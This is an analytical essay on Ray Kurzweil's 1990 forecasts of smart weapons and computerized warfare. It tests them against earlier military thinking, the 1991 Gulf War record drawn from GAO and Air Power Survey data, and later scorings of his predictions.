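# Ray Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of smart weapons and computerized warfare

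## What the 1990 book said about warfare

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer, best known for his forecasts about computing. Teams he led built a print-to-speech reading machine and the first optical-character-recognition system that could read any typeface, according to the biographical note to his *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*. The reading machine went on sale in 1976, so by the late 1980s he had worked on computer pattern recognition for more than a decade. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990), published by MIT Press, combines a history of artificial intelligence with forecasts. In the pages on warfare (434 to 438), he argued that computing and communications were replacing geography, manpower and firepower as the basis of military power. He later thought the 1991 Gulf War had confirmed this.

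Kurzweil says in *The Singularity Is Near* that he wrote the 1990 book in the mid-to-late 1980s. Some passages must be a little later, since one mentions a "major step backward" in China, presumably the crackdown of June 1989. A forecast for the "early 1990s" therefore looked only a few years ahead, while other forecasts in the same pages looked ahead several decades. When he wrote, the Soviet Union still existed, as did the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with the communist states of eastern Europe. *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993), an October column for *Library Journal*, repeated much of the warfare section and added passages on the Gulf War and engineering libraries.

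A smart weapon, or precision-guided munition, is a bomb or missile that corrects its course towards a target after release. The laser-guided bombs that American aircraft dropped in Vietnam are a simple example. A person chooses a target, such as a bridge, and someone shines a laser on it so that the bomb can steer towards the reflected light. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but a person at a distance flies it and usually decides when it fires. Kurzweil used "smart", "intelligent", "robot" and "pilotless" without making these distinctions, so readers have to work out for each claim which decisions the machine makes and which a person makes.

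### Weapons as they stood in 1990

Part of the section describes existing missiles and other pilotless craft, which could travel hundreds of miles, in some cases thousands, and navigate by computer. Kurzweil's main example was the cruise missile, a small jet-powered missile that flies low over the ground. He wrote that it carried programs to recognize mountains, bodies of water and buildings along its route.

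Kurzweil was right to call this pattern recognition, meaning a computer's identification of objects or places from sensor data, but the task was narrow. American cruise missiles of the period measured the height of the ground beneath them and compared the sequence of heights with a stored map. Some also compared a camera image with a stored picture as they neared the target. Both methods established only the missile's position. Planners had chosen the target before launch, so these were good smart weapons but not autonomous ones.

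His second example was the electronic "Pilot's Assistant", software that helps the crew of a combat aircraft fly, navigate, locate enemy targets and work out a weapon's path. Kurzweil described it in the present tense, which overstated its progress. Combat aircraft in 1990 carried computers for many of these jobs, but an assistant that combined them and advised the pilot was still a research project.

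The third was NATO's lead over the Warsaw Pact. In an entry for 1988, Kurzweil's *Chronology*, the timeline at the back of the book, puts the Pact's forces "at least a decade behind" NATO's in artificial intelligence and other computer technologies. The entry includes no measurement to support that figure. According to an entry for 1982, "defense robots" played a "vital role" when Israel destroyed 29 Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile sites in Lebanon in a single hour. The robots were drones that served as decoys and cameras. Crewed aircraft destroyed most of the sites, so the episode is much better evidence for a claim about information in war than for one about machines that fight.

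### The trend claim

Kurzweil concluded from these examples that the old cornerstones of military power "are being replaced by the sophistication of computerized intelligence and communications". This trend claim describes a process already under way in 1990, without a rate or an end date.

Firepower can be "replaced" by computing in the sense that a guided bomb needs less explosive for a given result. Blast pressure depends on the distance from the explosion divided by the cube root of the charge, so if a weapon lands half as far from its target, a charge one eighth the size produces the same pressure there. A commander also needs fewer bombs, on average about twenty per hit if one in twenty hits the target and about two if one in two does. Accuracy can therefore also replace some of the aircrews and supply lines behind the firepower. Kurzweil gave no such arithmetic, and it does not apply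 to everything on his list, since holding a town still takes people.

Kurzweil's list of what was losing importance also varies within the book. The warfare section lists geography, manpower and firepower, while the timeline lists manpower, geography and natural resources. A passage on pages 445 to 447 lists geography, natural resources and manual labor, and treats them as the foundations of power in general since the First Industrial Revolution. Kurzweil reproduced that passage in his October 2010 self-assessment, the Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Firepower, the easiest item to test on the battlefield, appears only in the warfare section.

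The timeline is also bolder. In it, Kurzweil dates a "profound change in military strategy" to the early 1990s, when the more developed nations "increasingly rely" on smart weapons with electronic copilots and pattern recognition. Under the 1990s as a whole, he wrote that AI technology "is of greater strategic importance than manpower, geography, and natural resources". This forecast is much easier to get wrong because it requires the reversal to be complete within ten years, rather than still under way.

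Kurzweil supported the trend claim with a political argument. He held that governments can force people to do manual labor but cannot force them to invent. Invention needs the free exchange of ideas, which by 1990 meant personal computers and electronic networks. The Soviet Union restricted even photocopiers. Giving its engineers modern workstations would open the way to free communication, but if it refused, Kurzweil forecast, it would fall behind economically and its military power would eventually "dissipate as well".

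The Soviet Union did dissolve in December 1991, but for many reasons, and its end does not show that a shortage of workstations was the decisive one. It had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and long-range missiles without any free exchange of ideas, so Kurzweil's premise that closed societies cannot keep up in military technology was already doubtful when he wrote it. He was not wholly confident either, and warned in the same passage that computers could serve "efficient and effective totalitarian control" just as well.

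### The long-range claims

The third layer is a picture of war "several decades into the next century", when, in Kurzweil's words, "these trends should have fully matured". He did not number his claims. Set out so that each can be tested, there are eight:

1. Flying weapons will be highly self-reliant. Missiles, robot planes and flying munitions will find their targets by advanced vision and pattern recognition, from almost any launch point on earth or in space, and will evade or counter defenses on the way. Horizon: several decades into the twenty-first century.
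2. Combat planes, "particularly those closest to combat", will not need pilots. Horizon: the same.
3. Tanks, ships and battle stations will be vulnerable unless arrays of intelligent weapons defend them. Horizon: the same.
4. Geography, already losing its strategic importance, will have almost none. Horizon: "several decades from now".
5. Engineers will have perfected laser and particle-beam weapons, which destroy a target with focused light or with a stream of fast subatomic particles. Kurzweil called this likely. Horizon: "within the next few decades".
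6. Encounters between comparable weapons will last seconds or even milliseconds, too short for human reflexes to decide them. The better electronics and software will win. Horizon: no separate date, so several decades into the century.
7. Secure communications will be critical, because an enemy could otherwise take over remote-controlled aircraft and missiles. Horizon: the same for the mature form, although Kurzweil saw command, control and communication "emerging" as cornerstones of strategy already.
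8. Military engagements may cause relatively few casualties, especially among civilians. Kurzweil called this "entirely possible". Horizon: "decades hence".

If "several" means at least three, the main horizon is 2030 or later. Claims 4 and 5 count from the time of writing, so they come due sooner, from about 2010 or 2020 onwards. The timeline does not narrow these dates. Its last military entries are for the 1990s, although it continues until a computer passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) between 2020 and 2070. It gives no date for pilotless combat planes or beam weapons.

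Some of the claims are also easier to disprove than others. Claim 4 is the boldest, because "almost no importance" means that mountains, rivers and distance should hardly matter. Claim 3 allows an exception for well-defended targets, so a tank's survival may not disprove it. Claim 8 is only about what is possible, so no single war can refute it. Claim 5 depends on what "perfected" means, and a laser that shoots down small drones in clear weather might or might not qualify.

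Kurzweil supported claim 2 by arguing that a human crew is the tightest limit on how an aircraft can maneuver, because people cannot survive the abrupt turns that the machine could make. (A trained fighter pilot in a pressure suit can bear roughly nine times the force of gravity, and only briefly.) Removing the crew removes that limit. The argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons, and Kurzweil did not choose between them.

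He probably needed both, though they are hard to reconcile. Claim 7 depends on weapons that take orders over a radio link, which an enemy might therefore want to capture. Claim 6 requires fights that end before a person at the other end of the link could react. Both can hold in one war if people direct the mission and software handles the last few seconds, which seems the most natural reading. It is less clear whether people would still choose the targets. In claim 1, a weapon that "finds" its target could be looking for the one bridge that a planner has marked or searching an area for anything that resembles a tank.

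Kurzweil attached three reservations to this forecast. One is that complex military systems can hardly be tested under wartime conditions, so nobody can be sure beforehand that they will work. His timeline shows why this was a concern. A typical fighter of the late 1980s carried about 200,000 lines of software in its core avionics, and Kurzweil expected about a million in the 1990s. He put the American military's total at about 100 million lines, expected 200 million by 1993, and called software quality an urgent issue. This reservation weakens the forecast more than he acknowledged. If the better software decides the battle, and only battle reveals which software is better, then military planners are relying heavily on a advantage they cannot measure beforehand.

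Kurzweil also cautioned that nothing guarantees weapons will fight only other weapons, and that some strategists would still favor holding large civilian populations hostage. He had both nuclear weapons and armies in mind.

The last reservation is that people will remain "the underlying determinants of military success", probably for the next half century, or until about 2040. Kurzweil meant the people who create the technology, and was not promising that soldiers would stay in control of weapons. In the 1993 version he put scientists, engineers and librarians on the front lines in place of soldiers.

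### War settled by chess

Kurzweil illustrated where all this might lead by retelling a story he had read as a child. In the story, an advanced civilization has outlawed war. When two of its societies want to contest supremacy, they play chess, and the winner of the game wins the war. Each society picks its best player or a committee to play, and nobody thinks of using a computer.

Kurzweil thought future wars might come to resemble the one in the story. If machines replace human reflexes, and then human decisions "at least on a tactical level", two societies could let their machines fight, ideally somewhere remote such as outer space, and wait to hear the result. The story gives no reason for the loser to accept the verdict. Kurzweil argued that in a real war the losing society would have no choice, because it would have lost its machine defenders and be vulnerable to the winner's machines.

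That answer depends on the threat to people that the machine war was supposed to have removed. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computer technology, argues that a war that destroys only machines is pointless, because hurting the people on the other side is what wins wars, and each side will do its best to reach them. It also questions how much control people would keep if they chose only to start the war and machines made every other choice. Kurzweil concedes much of this in his remark about hostage populations. Of his eight claims, the one about casualties has the weakest support in his own text.

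Kurzweil saw one important difference between chess and battle, which was the kind of intelligence each demands. He sorted problems into three levels by how well recursive search handles them. In recursive search, the computer lists every move it could make, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, and so on.

At level 1 the tree is small enough to examine completely. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, which can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all. At level 2, which includes chess, the tree is too big to search completely, but searching part of it is enough to equal or beat a human. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side means considering about 35¹⁰ lines of play, or nearly three quadrillion. Programs cut off unpromising branches and estimate the value of the positions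 they reach. HiTech, the leading chess machine of 1986, examined 200,000 positions a second and played at senior master level. In his timeline, Kurzweil expected a computer to be world champion by 2000.

Kurzweil placed battle in Level 3, which covers problems that search alone cannot solve. Search needs a known position and a list of legal moves, as in chess. A weapon over a battlefield has to work out what is there from noisy sensor data while an opponent tries to deceive it. That requires pattern recognition, and Kurzweil mentioned neural networks, programs that learn from examples, as one way to get it. He wrote that future weapons would also have to "abstract knowledge and synthesize their own tactical strategies". A weapon that makes up its own tactics is well beyond a smart weapon, and this is the clearest sign in the text that his long-range forecast included autonomous weapons, even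 though he had no separate word for them.

### How new this was in 1990

Very little of Kurzweil's trend claim was new. In a speech in October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, described an automated battlefield. He predicted that computers, sensors and data links would find, track and target enemy forces almost at once, reducing the need for large numbers of troops to pin them down. He thought this was no more than ten years away. Kurzweil made much the same claim, that computing replaces manpower, twenty-one years later and with a less firm date. The automated battlefield did not arrive by Westmoreland's date, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "already happening" in forecasts of this kind.

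In 1978 the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funded this idea through a new program called Assault Breaker, which was meant to stop Soviet tank columns far behind the front in Europe. An airborne radar would spot the moving columns, a missile would fly to the area, and small munitions released from the missile would home in on individual tanks. In tests in 1982, munitions hit stationary tanks. The Pentagon never fielded the full system, but the design already included much of claim 1 and the reasoning behind claim 3. It was also closer to an autonomous weapon than a cruise missile is, because the munitions themselves picked out the tanks.

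Kurzweil included DARPA's next large effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, in his timeline. The initiative funded research on microelectronics, computer architecture and AI, aimed at three military demonstrations: a self-driving land vehicle, a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, and a "Pilot's Associate" for fighter aircraft. The last is evidently the model for his Pilot's Assistant. President Reagan's missile defense program, also from 1983, was funding research on beam weapons, including lasers and particle beams.

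The closest match to Kurzweil's claim came from Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984. In the early 1980s, Ogarkov argued that long-range precision weapons, pilotless aircraft and electronic control systems were transforming conventional war and bringing conventional forces close to nuclear ones in effect. Ogarkov, whose armed forces Kurzweil considered a decade behind, published this claim some six years before him, as a professional warning about what NATO was building.

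Kurzweil's main contributions were to connect the change in weapons to a general account of wealth, invention and political freedom, and to project it further ahead. Ogarkov and the Pentagon's planners were thinking about the next war in Europe, and Westmoreland about the next ten years. Kurzweil looked half a century ahead, to a time when geography would hardly matter and two societies might leave the fighting to their machines.

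## How Kurzweil cited the Gulf War as confirmation

The Gulf War provided an early test of the trend claim. In January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi army that had occupied Kuwait, and drove it out after more than five weeks of bombing and about a hundred hours of ground fighting. Television audiences watched video of guided bombs flying into buildings. Kurzweil soon cited the war as evidence for his forecast, although he described the forecast differently on different occasions.

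### The columns of 1991 and 1993

Kurzweil (1991), in *Machine Intelligence*, his August column for *Library Journal*, called the Gulf War "perhaps the first dramatic example" of machine intelligence in a dominant role. He pointed to pilotless aircraft that scanned the ground, weapons that found their way by machine vision, and coded communications. He wrote that the old cornerstones of military power "were largely replaced by the intelligence of software and electronics", whereas the book had said they "are being replaced". The column also added "battle-station defenses" to the book's list of cornerstones, which were geography, manpower and firepower.

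The change of tense from the book to the column is weak evidence that Kurzweil had changed his mind. Taken literally, "largely replaced" means that a process the book described as under way was already mostly finished, a claim based on a single six-week war. But he wrote the column as a history of computing told from 2020, so he put most earlier events in the past tense, including a "Disabled Act of 2004" that he made up. The war was real and had ended in February, but "largely replaced" could be the judgment of an imaginary historian with thirty more years to look back on. In the next sentence, Kurzweil wrote that the new technologies "began to rapidly transform the nature of war", which is much closer to the book.

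The column shows more clearly how readily Kurzweil credited computers with victories when it discusses the Battle of Britain. He wrote that a computer called Robinson broke Germany's Enigma code in 1940, and that the Royal Air Force is thought to owe its victory to that machine. The Robinson machines entered service in 1943 and were used against a different cipher. British codebreakers did read some Enigma messages in 1940 using other machines, but radar, fighters and pilots mattered far more to the battle.

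In October 1993 Kurzweil dropped the imaginary historian and reworked the 1990 warfare section. He repeated many of the forecasts almost word for word, but first presented the Gulf War as "a powerful public demonstration" of what computers could do. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, had won praise for sending his main force around the Iraqi flank. Kurzweil thought the coalition could have moved in any direction with the same result, because "our computers had total control of the theater of battle". He credited the victory to the engineers at the Pentagon's contractors.

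This claim is about a hypothetical battle, and Kurzweil offered no evidence for it. Better training, a weak opponent or greater numbers could also produce a one-sided victory, so the one-sidedness cannot show that computers were the cause. He also gave no figures when he called Iraqi civilian casualties "remarkably light" and contrasted them with the results of "buckshot bombing" in Vietnam. He conceded that the new systems still had "a few bugs".

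In 1993, Kurzweil returned to the present tense, writing that the cornerstones "are being replaced" and that the change in strategy "is now taking place". Only his forecast about geography became bolder after the Gulf War. In the book, he had expected geography to be a minor factor several decades later, whereas in the column he wrote that it would be "of almost no importance". He did not explain the change, and the war was an odd reason for it, since the coalition had fought from bases in neighboring countries.

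### Shorter and stronger versions

*'Human' machines*, a March 1999 Christian Science Monitor article about Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, listed the forecast among his successes. It credited the 1990 book with predicting "almost total reliance" in warfare on image recognition and other software. That is stronger than anything Kurzweil had forecast for the 1990s, when he expected advanced nations to "increasingly rely" on smart weapons. It fairly summarizes what he expected from mature technology several decades into the next century, but the article gives no date, so a reader in 1999 could easily take the Gulf War as proof of a forecast that was not due for another thirty years. The phrase may have been Kurzweil's own, since the article draws on an interview at his office as well as on the new book.

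A year later, Kurzweil made a more modest claim in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*. He said he had predicted "the strategic reliance in warfare" on intelligent software. "We first saw that in the Gulf War," he said, and he cited a more recent display of "total domination" by Allied forces, presumably NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo.

This version of the forecast can be true without anything else becoming less important, since an army can rely heavily on software and still need half a million soldiers and a friendly port. It was hardly a prediction, because armed forces already relied on software when Kurzweil wrote the book. His examples included cruise missiles then in service and the drones that Israel used over Lebanon in 1982. The Gulf War may have been the first time the public saw this reliance, which is roughly what Kurzweil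 said in 1993.

By 2005 Kurzweil was more interested in drones. He had recently given a keynote speech, "Warfighting in the 21st Century", at an Army science conference, and Ball (2005) interviewed him about it for Nature News in *Robot wars*. Kurzweil called the armed Predator, a remotely piloted drone, "a harbinger of an important trend". He repeated his 1990 argument that a weapon does not need a person inside it, adding that an uncrewed craft can be smaller, take greater risks and do without life support. The operator could sit in a virtual-reality environment elsewhere, which made secure communications essential.

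He also went some way towards settling who would be in charge. Within 20 years, he said, a human commander would probably order a swarm of weapons to "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to the swarm. That puts the date at about 2025 and keeps a person in command of the mission, though probably not of each target. He acknowledged "a hesitancy" about giving machines tactical authority. (It is a little surprising that the swarm should still want the hill, if geography was about to stop mattering.)

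The Gulf War came up only when Ball asked about American casualties in Iraq. Kurzweil answered that American deaths in the Gulf War, the Balkans and the recent Iraq war were on the order of a thousand, compared with 100,000 in Vietnam. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, which rounds to 100,000 only to the nearest power of ten. Kurzweil also compared short campaigns with a war that lasted many years, and he left out everyone who was not American. His 1990 forecast of relatively few casualties was chiefly about civilians, so it can't be tested with these numbers.

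### The self-assessment of 2010

Kurzweil's most systematic defense of his record is an essay dated October 2010 and hosted by the Kurzweil Library. (He must have revised it later, since it mentions a Samsung product announced that December.) He counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and graded 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" mostly meant that he expected the forecast to come true within a few years, which he thought reasonable because the book made its forecasts by decade.

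Kurzweil reprinted passages from the 1990 book without grading it. The excerpts skip from pages 432–434, on portable computers and the future of cities, to page 439, on medical records, which leaves out almost exactly the pages on warfare. The only line about weapons is a passing remark, from pages 445–447, that smart weapons "can reach their destinations from thousands of miles away", which described missiles already in service. He introduced the excerpts as examples of how he had anticipated the Web and search engines, which probably explains why the warfare pages are missing. He did not mention the Gulf War there or in his pages on warfare. The essay therefore provides no evidence, not even his own grading, that the 1990 forecast about war came true.

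Kurzweil did grade seven warfare forecasts from his 1999 book, all for 2009. He marked four correct and three essentially correct.

| Forecast for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Main evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|
| The security of computing and communications is the Defense Department's primary focus | Essentially correct | A White House review, and a speech calling network protection "a defense priority" |
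| Humans are generally far from the scene of battle | Essentially correct | Drones, and the range of weapons on tanks and aircraft |
| Unmanned intelligent airborne devices dominate warfare | Correct | Growth in the number and use of American drones |
| Many of these flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller | Essentially correct | The Raven, with a 4.5-foot wingspan, and smaller craft in development |
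| The United States is the dominant military power, and most countries concentrate on economic competition | Correct | A $548.9 billion defense budget for 2011 |
| Nations seldom fight each other, and most conflicts set a nation against a smaller terrorist group | Correct | A rise in terrorist attacks and in cooperation against them |
| Bioengineered weapons are the greatest threat to national security | Correct | Government plans against biological attack, and a survey on weapons proliferation |

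Some of this evidence does not support the grade. Being "a defense priority" falls well short of being the department's primary focus. In the proliferation survey, 27 of 85 respondents ranked first an American program for securing former Soviet weapons, or one of its aims, but that program covered nuclear and chemical weapons as well as bioengineered ones. Kurzweil also wrote that American tanks are "typically tens or hundreds of miles away from their targets". A tank's gun reaches a few miles at most, and crews usually fire from much closer. The United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq for most of 2009, and many of them were not far from the scene of battle.

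The forecast that unmanned intelligent devices would dominate warfare is the closest of the seven to the 1990 book. Kurzweil's main evidence was that the American military had 167 drones in 2001 and about 5,500 by 2009, roughly 33 times as many. He also quoted a military source that gives slightly different figures, 167 for 2002 and well over 6,000 for 2008. These totals count drones of every size equally. The 2009 total included 195 Predators and 28 Reapers, the large drones that could carry missiles, which together made up about 4 percent of the fleet. Most of the others were small craft such as the Raven, which weighs 4.2 pounds, is launched by hand, and sends back video from up to 10 kilometers away.

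His figures on drone use are better evidence. Predators and Reapers were flying 34 surveillance patrols a day over Iraq and Afghanistan, up from 12 in 2006, and sending back 16,000 hours of video a month. That equals about 22 aircraft filming around the clock, and it greatly changed what commanders could see.

To show that drones dominated, Kurzweil needed to compare them with other forces, but he gave no figures for the strikes, flying hours or results of crewed aircraft, let alone for artillery or infantry. If drones' share of air strikes had risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, it would have grown tenfold, but crewed aircraft would still have carried out 90 percent of strikes. He wrote that unmanned systems would "soon" outnumber manned aircraft, which implies that they did not yet. The American campaign against militants in Pakistan, which he also cited, did depend mainly on drones, but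 it was small compared with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The forecast also called the devices "intelligent", but the crews in Nevada whom Kurzweil described were flying their aircraft by remote control, so "partially correct" would have been a fairer grade.

### How others scored his record

The number of forecasts changed before any outsider had scored them. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 forecasts that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that 102 of the book's 108 forecasts, or 94 percent, were correct or essentially correct. By the time of the essay, the count for the same book had risen to 147 and the rate had fallen to 86 percent. A recount is not improper, but this one shows how much any percentage depends on how the text is divided into forecasts.

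The science journalist John Rennie reported the earlier tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He compared the wording of some prominent forecasts with the world of 2010, without calculating a score. He concluded that the clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of the forecasts had "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". For example, Kurzweil had defended a forecast about displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that he never said they would be common. He defended his forecast of bird-sized drones the same way in the self-assessment, saying that he had written "many" and not "most". Kurzweil objected to Rennie's article and focused heavily on the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted. The magazine apologized for the word but did not withdraw the criticism.

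Kurzweil also replied more generally that critics pick out the failures. In March 2012, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* called the 2009 forecasts mostly inaccurate. In a response reposted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), Kurzweil called Knapp's title "blatantly inaccurate" and referred readers to his full report on all 147 forecasts. The objection that critics are selective is reasonable against someone who discusses seven or a dozen forecasts, but it does not work against someone who scores the whole book.

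Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, came close to doing that. They divided the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers the full list in a different random order. The volunteers worked down their lists as far as they wished and made 531 assessments. They rated 42 percent favorably (27 percent "true" and 15 percent "weakly true") and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false", and could not classify 11 percent. Leaving out the unclassified answers raises the favorable share only to about 48 percent.

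According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, a post on the forum LessWrong that sets out the method, the rules were lenient about dates, and a forecast counted if it had come true by 2011. Volunteers were told not to mark down trivial forecasts, but also not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. A second group, whose members chose which statements to assess, was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil the results* reports that 30 percent of the group's ratings were favorable and 57 percent were unfavorable.

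Armstrong and colleagues still thought 42 percent was impressive, because many of the forecasts were specific and there are more ways to be wrong than right. But they criticized Kurzweil for grading himself at 86 percent, about twice the score independent volunteers gave him, and said a forecaster who does this is not learning from his errors. They advised paying more attention to his model of computing trends than to his judgment. The volunteers were not military specialists, and the paper gives no separate score for warfare.

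The software engineer Dan Luu gave the lowest figure, judging 7 percent of the predictions on a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts to be accurate. He blamed Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth nearly everywhere and then "rounding up" the evidence to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the American figure was about 0.2 years. Luu's percentage is not directly comparable with the others, since he used a different list and graded it alone. The gap between 7 and 86 percent reflects the choice of list and standard as much as Kurzweil's accuracy.

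Most of this scoring concerns the 1999 book. Rennie discussed the 1990 book's forecast of an online society, but none of these assessments evaluates its warfare section. Here they are mainly a reason not to take Kurzweil's word that the Gulf War proved him right.

Kurzweil has not changed his method. In an interview with Science Friday, an American radio program, about *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he said he had used one chart "for most of my predictions". It plots how many calculations per second a dollar buys, from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion in the latest entry. The chart is a good guide to how cheap a missile's computer will become, but it cannot be used to predict whether an army will still need soldiers or a base near the fighting.

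## What studies of the 1991 war found

Kurzweil's columns give almost no figures on the Gulf War, but two official studies provide them. The Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993) and put Eliot Cohen, a civilian scholar of strategy, in charge. His staff compiled a database of the air strikes and wrote volumes on planning, operations and effects. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Operation Desert Storm* in 1997. Its analysts combined the survey's strike records with wartime damage reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency and interviewed more than 100 pilots.

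GAO counted a target as a success if it was judged in the last wartime report to need no further strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the strike records, and in most cases nobody checked the damage on the ground. Several kinds of aircraft had often hit a target before anyone assessed it. For most targets, then, it is impossible to tell from the records which weapon did the damage.

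Cohen ended the survey with a cautious conclusion, quoted by the defense analysts Bloomgarden and Conetta: "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it". Kurzweil wrote in the same year that the change was already taking place.

### How much of the bombing was guided

American forces used 227,165 bombs and missiles. According to GAO, 7.6 percent of them were guided, and those accounted for about 84 percent of the cost. The shares below are calculated from GAO's totals.

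| Weapon | Share by number | Share by cost | How it found its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombs | 92.4% | 16.0% | Fell freely after release |
| Guided bombs, nearly all laser-guided | 4.1% | 11.0% | Followed a laser spot that a person kept on the target |
| Air-to-surface missiles, mostly Mavericks | 2.4% | 20.3% | Tracked an image that the pilot had selected |
| Anti-radiation missiles | 0.9% | 18.9% | Steered towards a radar's transmissions |
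| Cruise missiles | 0.15% | 33.8% | Flew to stored coordinates, correcting their position on the way |

Most of the weapons used in the 1991 bombing campaign were unguided, but guided weapons accounted for most of the cost. Cost is a poor guide to military importance, however, and 332 cruise missiles made up a third of the total. Excluding them lowers the guided share of the cost to 76 percent but barely changes the guided share by number.

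The number and weight of the bombs bear more directly on the claim that computing was replacing firepower. The United States dropped 85 percent as much tonnage per day as its average against Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Guided weapons were also too expensive to use freely. Some pilots had orders to save them for tanks, personnel carriers and artillery, and to drop unguided bombs on everything else.

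The evidence is much weaker on results, which would be the best measure. On average, each strategic target that GAO rated a success had received 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions, while each of the others had received about 9 and 54 tons. GAO found no consistent sign that either kind was the key to success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* replied that commanders had sent the precision weapons to the hardest and most critical targets. It added that F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of combat sorties but attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets.

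The first part of that reply is good. If commanders send their best bombs to the toughest bunkers, and send more when the bunkers survive, many guided bombs will have been dropped on the targets that survived, however good the bombs are. The figure for the F-117s is less convincing, because it counts targets attacked, and other aircraft also attacked about half of them.

Navy attacks on 13 bridges allow a cleaner comparison because analysts could separate the effects of the different bombs. The Navy used 34 laser-guided bombs to bring down three spans, or about 11 per span, and 85 unguided bombs to bring down one. Guidance therefore saved roughly seven of every eight bombs, which is the substitution Kurzweil had in mind. The guided bombs still cost about three and a half times as much per span, but that figure excludes the cost of aircraft and crews, and the unguided figure comes from a single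 span, which is very little to generalize from.

### How the weapons found their targets

The Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from ships and submarines, fits Kurzweil's description best. It stored maps of ground height for only certain stretches of its route. Between those stretches, it estimated its position from its measured accelerations, and the error grew with distance. Over a mapped stretch, it compared the heights it measured with those along each possible path across the map to find its position.

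If the missile measured ground heights of 40, 55, 70 and 60 meters, a stored path of 41, 54, 71 and 60 would differ by a total of 3 meters, and one of 40, 48, 52 and 66 would differ by 31. The computer would use the closer match as the missile's position and correct its course. Near the target, it matched camera images in much the same way.

The method needs ground with recognizable changes in elevation, so the weapon still depended on geography, which it was supposed to make less important. Over flat desert every path looks much the same, and GAO reports that American mapmakers had trouble finding usable routes into Iraq.

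The Tomahawk's results were also worse than the Pentagon first suggested. The Pentagon's report to Congress gave a 98 percent success rate, but this measured only whether the missiles launched successfully. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent had hit their targets. Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later found that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit, even though they counted "damage of any kind" to the target as a hit. The public version of GAO's report still omits the exact percentages. The Navy launched 288 Tomahawks and none after February 1, either because of the cost or because television pictures of daylight strikes on Baghdad had alarmed Washington. The Tomahawk was the weapon closest to Kurzweil's description, and it made up little more than one in a thousand of the munitions used.

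Laser-guided bombs, which appeared prominently in the television footage, fit Kurzweil's description poorly. A sensor in the bomb's nose detected which side the reflected laser light came from, and the bomb moved its fins to steer that way. It didn't need a picture of the target, because a crew member had already found the target on an infrared screen and kept the beam on it. Cloud, smoke, dust or even humidity could disrupt the beam.

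The other guided missiles fall in between. A Maverick's pilot picked out a tank on a screen, and the missile then tracked that patch of the image by itself, using a limited kind of machine vision. Crews could fire an anti-radiation missile towards a suspected radar site and let it home in if a radar switched on. This use came closer to an autonomous weapon than anything in the bombing videos, but it depended on the enemy transmitting a signal.

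Manufacturers and officials also exaggerated the accuracy of laser-guided bombs. One maker advertised "one target, one bomb", but GAO found that in a sample of 20 targets, each had received at least two of that maker's bombs, and the average was four. The Pentagon reported that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets, while GAO found support only for a range of 55 to 80 percent. A scheduled F-117 strike also had only a 75 percent chance of releasing a bomb, so the chance that a planned strike would hit its target was 41 to 60 percent. GAO still called this highly effective, which it was compared with unguided bombing from the same height.

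### Information, and the search for mobile launchers

Kurzweil's claim holds up better for communications than for weapons. Two prototype JSTARS aircraft tracked Iraqi columns at night with radar that could pick out moving vehicles over a wide area. Crews on the ground and on ships flew small Pioneer drones by remote control to find targets for artillery and naval guns. Although the satellite navigation network was still incomplete, it let coalition units cross desert with almost no landmarks. That helped make Schwarzkopf's western flanking move practical, so it is odd that Kurzweil thought the direction of the attack made no difference.

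The search for mobile Scud launchers showed the limits of this information. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that drove away and hid after each launch. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Its summary volume, in a passage reproduced on the *weapons* page of the American television series Frontline, concluded that most if not all of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that resembled launchers on infrared and radar.

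Aircrews saw 42 missile launches but could find the launcher well enough to attack in only eight cases. Kurzweil's future weapons would have to solve this recognition problem, which neither the machines nor the people watching the screens could solve reliably in 1991.

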